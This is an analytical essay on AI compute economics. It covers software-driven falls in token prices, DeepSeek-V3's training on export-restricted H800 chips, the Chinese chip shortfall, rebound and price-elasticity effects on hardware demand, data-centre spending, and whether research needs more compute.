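| Total fall in price per year | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Software | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |

The effects of hardware, profit and software multiply to give the total. Software here means everything other than the first two, including faster kernels, quantisation, leaner architectures and small models trained on the answers of larger ones. The two tests agree, but their estimates are imprecise, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. When *The Price of Progress* includes all open models instead of only those that are the best value, the software gain drops to 1.9 times in mathematics and disappears on the science questions.

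Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10 to 59%), or a factor of 1.7. The entire decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, while models already on sale became only 7% cheaper a year. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 were among the models that entered the data. From January to July 2026, prices did not fall.

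The studies disagree partly because Zhu averages over all the models on sale, whereas *The Price of Progress* follows the models that offer the best value. But in Zhu's data, even the price of the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. Zhu also measures the price per token rather than per finished task, and could not establish that the price per task fell. The per-task result is weak because its token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023.

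The result also depends on the choice of models. Zhu's method gives a 7-fold fall per year for 56 models with usage data in 2025, or a 21-fold fall if the most-used models are given more weight.

Dividing Zhu's factor of 1.7 by the 1.4 for cheaper chips leaves only 1.2 for software and margins together. Software may have improved faster than that. Accelerators were scarce in 2026, and Patel reports that developers were renting old H100s for well above their cost. In such a market, companies that get more tokens from each chip can keep the saving as profit or pay it to the chips' owners instead of lowering prices, so prices are a poor measure of how much hardware the software replaced.

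### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

A different kind of evidence comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. If software can replace hardware on a large scale, Chinese developers should be able to keep up with fewer or weaker chips.

The first US export rules applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for China. It does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other GPUs in the same server at 400 GB per second instead of 900. The US banned exports of the H800 to China too in October 2023. DeepSeek had already obtained some, and it used 2,048 of them to train V3, which it released in December 2024.

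V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that depends heavily on the links between chips. DeepSeek's technical report describes several ways of working around the slower ones:

- Each token uses eight experts per layer, but they may be on no more than four servers. The data crosses the slow network once for each server, and the chips inside then pass it on over their faster links.
- The software exchanges data for one batch of text while it does the arithmetic for another.
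- Of the 132 processing units on each chip, 20 handle communication.

While the 20 units do this work, 15% of the chip is unavailable for the model's arithmetic. DeepSeek asked chipmakers to build separate circuits to do the work instead.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report lists 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours of training: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for preparing the model for long texts and 5,000 for fine-tuning. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This figure covers only the final run, although it became famous as the price of the model. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the development of the R1 reasoning model, whose answers DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3. Buying the chips would have cost far more than renting them for two months.

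V3 used 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about 340 TFLOP/s per chip during pretraining. That is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak. Meta reached 38 to 43% of the 16-bit peak with Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with full-speed links. DeepSeek's engineers therefore nearly matched Meta's speed on restricted chips, partly by doing much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, but they did not get exceptional speed out of them.

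The larger saving was in the amount of arithmetic. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30.8 million H100-hours to train. That is eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, which beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests five months later. Llama 3.1 405B is an easy model to beat on efficiency because it uses all its weights for every token, so the gap overstates how fast software generally improves. At that pace, software would become more than 300 times as efficient every year, which is implausible. The comparison still shows that a good architecture can make up for slower links between chips many times over.

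### Huawei's chips and the lag behind American models

Later Chinese models have not shown that developers can do without American chips. DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia hardware and used Huawei's 950PR chip only to run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. This division is common, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* describes Chinese chips as real competition for running models but not for training them. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

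Software is part of the problem with Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to accept the extra cost of domestic chips when they can't get Western ones.

Huawei is severely short of hardware compared with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. The gap in total computing output shrinks less, from roughly 200 times to 100 times, because Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period.

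Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and supplies its equipment with 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its computing power at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent before cooling, whereas a real H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts including cooling. China has enough electricity to run less efficient chips, so its binding limit is chip supply.

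Despite this gap, Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Most leading Chinese models are open, and estimates of how far open models trail closed ones are similar. *The Price of Progress* cites figures from a few months to a year. It also finds that open models offer the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models hold most of the top scores.

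A lag of seven months doesn't by itself show that better software made up for missing chips. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the most capable models gain 0.55 points a year, or 0.32 in seven months. To gain 0.32 points from computation alone, a developer would need

e^(0.32 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.7

times as much of it. The three Llama generations give anything from 5 to 14. A Chinese developer with software as good as its American rivals' and about a seventh of their training computation would therefore be about seven months behind. For the lag to be evidence of better software, Chinese developers would need to have had a much smaller share than that, and outsiders don't know how much they used.

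### Chips from elsewhere and answers from rivals

Export controls have never completely cut China off from advanced AI chips. High-Flyer, the investment fund that owns DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first rules took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including versions made for China. That is about 25 times as many as V3's final run used. Many of them would have been available for the research that the published chip-hours leave out.

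Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in South-East Asia. Others buy smuggled chips, a trade that Tom's Hardware describes as still rampant. Nobody has a reliable count of how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad or buy from smugglers.

Changes in US export policy could greatly affect how much computing power China has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, calculates that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029.

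Developers can also save computation by training on a rival model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. If those exchanges helped their models, the models relied partly on hardware in American data centres, which Anthropic had used to train Claude and produce the answers. This would count as algorithmic progress under MIRI's method, because the Chinese models reach a given score with less training computation of their own. A developer trying to build the world's best model cannot save hardware this way, because it has no better model to copy.

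Chinese developers themselves say they need more chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also thought the best Chinese developers were behind in software. He estimated that they needed four times as much computation as the leaders for a given result, because weaker architectures and training methods doubled the amount and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

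V3, which DeepSeek released five months after that interview, may have closed much of the gap in software, but the shortage of chips remained. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 paper that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation, and that the company plans to solve this by using more.

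## Whether software savings reduce the need to build

DeepSeek has some of the most efficient software in the industry and still wants more chips. Efficient software makes AI cheaper to provide, and people use more of it when the price falls. Economists call this extra use rebound, and they call it the Jevons paradox when it equals or exceeds the saving. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use because coal became worth burning for more purposes, as *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) recounts.

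### The rebound formula

Suppose new software lets each chip do s times as much work, and sellers cut the price of that work to 1/s of what it was. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly customers respond. With an elasticity of 0.5, a price cut of 1% raises use by about 0.5%. If e is the same at every price, use grows by a factor of sᵉ. Each chip now does s times as much, so the hardware needed changes by a factor of

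sᵉ ÷ s = s^(e − 1)

For software that makes chips four times as productive, this gives:

| Elasticity | Use | Hardware needed | Share of the saving lost to rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0.25× | None |
| 0.5 | 2× | 0.5× | A third |
| 1 | 4× | 1× | All |
| 1.5 | 8× | 2× | More than all |

Customers buy sᵉ times as much at 1/s of the price, so their total spending changes by the same factor as the hardware. If spending falls after a price cut and nothing else has changed, e is below 1.

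The formula assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving. If their costs fall to a quarter but they only halve the price, an elasticity of 1.5 raises use 2.8-fold, and they need 29% less hardware instead of twice as much. The formula also assumes that the elasticity, model quality, the number of potential users and the price of chips all stay the same, even when the price falls a long way.

Another assumption is that suppliers can deliver whatever hardware customers want. When chips or power are the binding limit, the number of chips running is fixed for the time being, and software that makes them four times as productive yields up to four times the output. The price then falls until customers want all of it, which changes the revenue from each chip by a factor of

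s^(1 − 1 ÷ e)

Some AI developers pay $2.40 an hour to rent an H100. If rents follow revenue, a fourfold software gain would raise that rent to $3.81 at an elasticity of 1.5, leave it unchanged at 1, and lower it to $0.60 at 0.5. Nobody would buy another H100 at a rent of $0.60, which is less than half of what Patel thinks the chip costs its owner an hour. During a shortage, software savings first change the value of existing chips, and later affect construction by changing the price buyers will pay for new ones.

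### How strongly customers respond to price

The nearest thing to an experiment took place in the summer of 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes 19 days of discounts on two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, while a third, Sol, stayed at its list price. For most of that time, Terra was discounted by 60% and Luna by 90%. Use rose 5.6-fold for Terra, 13.8-fold for Luna and 1.1-fold for Sol. These changes imply price elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

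These figures are too high for the market as a whole because some customers switched from other models, which moves work from one company's chips to another's and may not add to the total. About three-quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from OpenAI's competitors. But OpenRouter found that use of models from outside OpenAI rose slightly in the same weeks, so at least part of the increase was probably new demand. Use of Terra and Luna was even higher in the six days after the discounts ended, though OpenAI had meanwhile cut its list prices, and both models remained cheaper than before.

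Studies of more ordinary price differences suggest that demand responds less strongly. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds demand inelastic overall, but people used some cheap, fast models for so many more tasks that total consumption rose sharply. A regression in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible* puts the elasticity at almost exactly 1, the value at which software savings leave the need for hardware unchanged. Price explained only 18% of the variation in a given model's use.

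Demand could respond more strongly to lower prices over a year or more, because companies need time to build products around cheaper AI. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) splits the response into two parts: customers do more of what they already did, and developers design more complex agents that use more tokens per task. If the second effect is large, most of the rebound won't show up during a short discount. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that demand for reasoning has no natural saturation point, because a model can always use more tokens on a problem. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither paper measures the elasticity.

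The annual figures probably overstate the rebound. Analysts at the consultancy Bain, cited by Fortune (2026) in June, found that the cost of tokens halved during 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, or 5.5-fold. If the lower cost caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.5. But models also improved that year and agents became more common, so use would have grown even at constant prices. Tokens also differ in how much computing they need. A small model needs far less hardware per token than a large one, so customers who switch to small models can use more tokens without needing more chips.

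More recent spending data are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the average price American businesses pay per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, according to the payments company Ramp. The top 1% of spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, which might suggest an elasticity below 1. But Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* uses Ramp's data to show that spending in the top 1% of firms had risen by nearly 50% in July. If the two groups are the same, August spending was still about a third above June's. Part of the fall in price also came from customers choosing cheaper models rather than paying less for the same one.

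None of this evidence isolates the elasticity of the whole market over several years, which a factory planner would need to know. Most of it is consistent with an elasticity near 1 in the short run and somewhat higher in the long run.

### Nvidia's fall and the spending that followed

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Many investors had mistaken the $5.6 million cost of renting chips for V3's final training run for the full cost of developing a leading model, and feared that developers would need far fewer chips. In the formula, they were assuming an elasticity well below 1.

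Companies then spent more on hardware. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) tracks capital spending (investment in long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and their equipment) by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Its figures imply that the four spent about $250 billion in 2024. According to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware, they spent $410 billion in 2025 and, after the first quarter of 2026, planned to spend about $725 billion that year. By October, their forecasts for the year totalled $720–740 billion. Microsoft had lowered its own forecast by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered capacity to it late.

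Electricity use has grown more slowly. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, an increase of 17%. These totals include ordinary computing as well as AI, so AI's electricity use may have grown much faster.

Rising totals don't prove that software savings caused the increase. If demand would have grown by a factor of g at constant prices, the hardware needed changes by

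g × s^(e − 1)

Suppose a company's stock of hardware grows by 77% in a year, the rate at which planned spending rose, while software makes each chip three times as productive. If the elasticity is 1.5, rebound explains almost all of the growth, and demand grew only 2% for other reasons (g = 1.02). If the elasticity is 0.5, software savings held the total down, and demand must have tripled for other reasons, such as better models. The number of chips is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one occurred. Spending is even less reliable evidence, because part of its rise reflects higher prices, particularly for memory.

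Efficiency can save a lot of energy even while total use grows. In an earlier period, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), data centre workloads rose from 180 million to 800 million, while energy use rose from 200 terawatt-hours to between 240 and 340. At the original energy use per workload, the total would have reached about 890. Efficiency offset most of the growth, though nobody knows how many of the new workloads existed only because computing had become cheaper. Some of those gains cannot be repeated, because large data centres now use only about 10% more electricity than their computing equipment does, so better cooling can save little more.

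### The case for a surplus

An investor can accept that rebound will happen and still expect efficiency to win, because demand may respond too slowly. Citadel Securities raises the possibility that a sudden improvement in architecture will reduce the computing needed for a given level of intelligence. Suppose a new design makes chips ten times as productive within a year, and the elasticity of demand is 0.5 in that year but 1.2 in the long run. The hardware needed first falls to 32% of its old level and eventually rises to 158%. A company that borrowed to build its data centres might go bankrupt before demand catches up. Citadel Securities thinks, however, that cheaper intelligence may bring in enough use to pay for the investment.

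Assets become stranded when their owners, or customers with long contracts, have to keep paying for them after they stop earning enough. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has committed to at least $518 billion of infrastructure over about a decade. It has to pay about 80% of this, or $414 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts. If a better architecture halved the computing Anthropic needed, its payments would fall very little.

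Peterson also points out that technical improvements can reduce an AI company's revenue. Storing repeated prompts, sending easy requests to cheap models and writing more economical tools lower customers' bills. On the cloud platform Vercel, OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled from June to July 2026, but their value at published prices grew only about 15%. Peterson calculates that to justify their valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need $733 billion to $2.79 trillion in annual revenue in ten years, depending on profit margins and the return investors require. Cheaper tokens make that revenue harder to reach unless use grows faster than prices fall.

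Chip rents rose for most of 2026, which suggests that a surplus had not yet arrived. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that since January rents had risen by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer in China who in early September offered 100,000 yuan a month per server, well above the going rate of about 82,500, and found none available for a three-month rental.

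Late in the year, the evidence on chip demand became mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows rents for the B200, H100 and H200 still rising in the last week of November, and only the newer B300 falling. A few weeks of mixed prices could mean the start of a surplus or a pause between large orders. Even lower rents wouldn't show that software had reduced the need for chips, since factories were also delivering more of them.

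AI companies don't expect efficiency to reduce their need for hardware. OpenAI writes that kernel work on GPT-5.6 helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, but that meeting demand requires both more computing capacity and more output from that capacity. If OpenAI passed the whole saving on to customers, it would need 12% more hardware with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, and 11% less with an elasticity of 0.5. OpenAI is raising money to build data centres, so it has a reason to predict enough demand to fill them.

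### Does software research need more hardware?

Finding new savings takes experiments, which run on chips. AI systems already do part of the researchers' work, such as writing kernels. If more thinking can replace experiments, a company whose researchers are AI systems could keep improving its software on the hardware it has. Otherwise, it needs more chips to find the next saving.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, researchers and computing can largely replace each other. Below 1, each needs the other, and at 0 they are useful only in a fixed ratio. Giving both inputs equal weight for simplicity, research effort is

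(½ × Cʳ + ½ × Lʳ)^(1 ÷ r), where r = 1 − 1 ÷ σ

C is the computing available for research and L is the researchers' labour, human or artificial. If a company multiplies its labour and leaves its computing unchanged, research effort grows as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

At σ = 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers the company runs.

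To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how computing per employee changed as wages changed relative to the price of computing. σ was 2.58 when they counted all research computing equally. It was −0.10 when they divided research computing by the computing used for training, to count experiments close to the size of the leading models. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

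The two results conflict because one FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so much that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. When the price of a FLOP fell, the companies bought far more FLOP per employee, as they would if chips could replace people. But staff took a shrinking share of spending even as experiments became more expensive. If researchers were a good substitute for large experiments, that share should have grown.

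Each version has a weakness. Adding the size of training runs to the regression lowered the estimate from 2.58 to about zero, but the estimate should not have changed if only the amount of computing mattered. The version with experiments depends on poorer data. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio of research to training computing, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, so they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include sales and office staff as well as researchers.

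Later work has not resolved the conflict. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on how a shortage of computing for experiments could hold back AI progress, but leaves such shortages out of its own model. Gundlach and colleagues present evidence that the largest software gains appear only in large training runs, which gives some reason to favour the lower estimate. A shortage of computing for experiments would limit progress less if AI systems became better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

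### Ordering a factory before the software exists

A fab ordered at the end of 2026 will probably open in 2030 or 2031. If software makes chips three times as productive each year, which is close to the lower estimates of algorithmic progress, their output will grow 81-fold in four years. This alone would reduce the hardware needed to 41% of today's level if the price elasticity of demand is 0.8, but raise it to 241% if the elasticity is 1.2. The evidence on prices is too weak to distinguish between these two values, even though the higher one requires nearly six times as much hardware. For a data centre that takes a year to build, the higher estimate is about 1.6 times the lower one.

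Demand also grows for other reasons, and Altman's warning about overlapping orders suggests that builders misjudge that growth too. A builder who orders too little loses sales for years, because nobody can add capacity quickly and competitors may already have some. If it orders too much, it still has to repay its loans. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

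Contracts like Anthropic's move the risk of a surplus from the builder to the AI company, but they don't make a surplus less likely. Builders can also order in stages. A grid connection remains useful when a new generation of chips replaces the old one, so they can secure the power early and decide on the much more expensive chips later, when they know more about the software. But waiting is also risky, as Google found when it asked TSMC for more wafers after TSMC had sold out.
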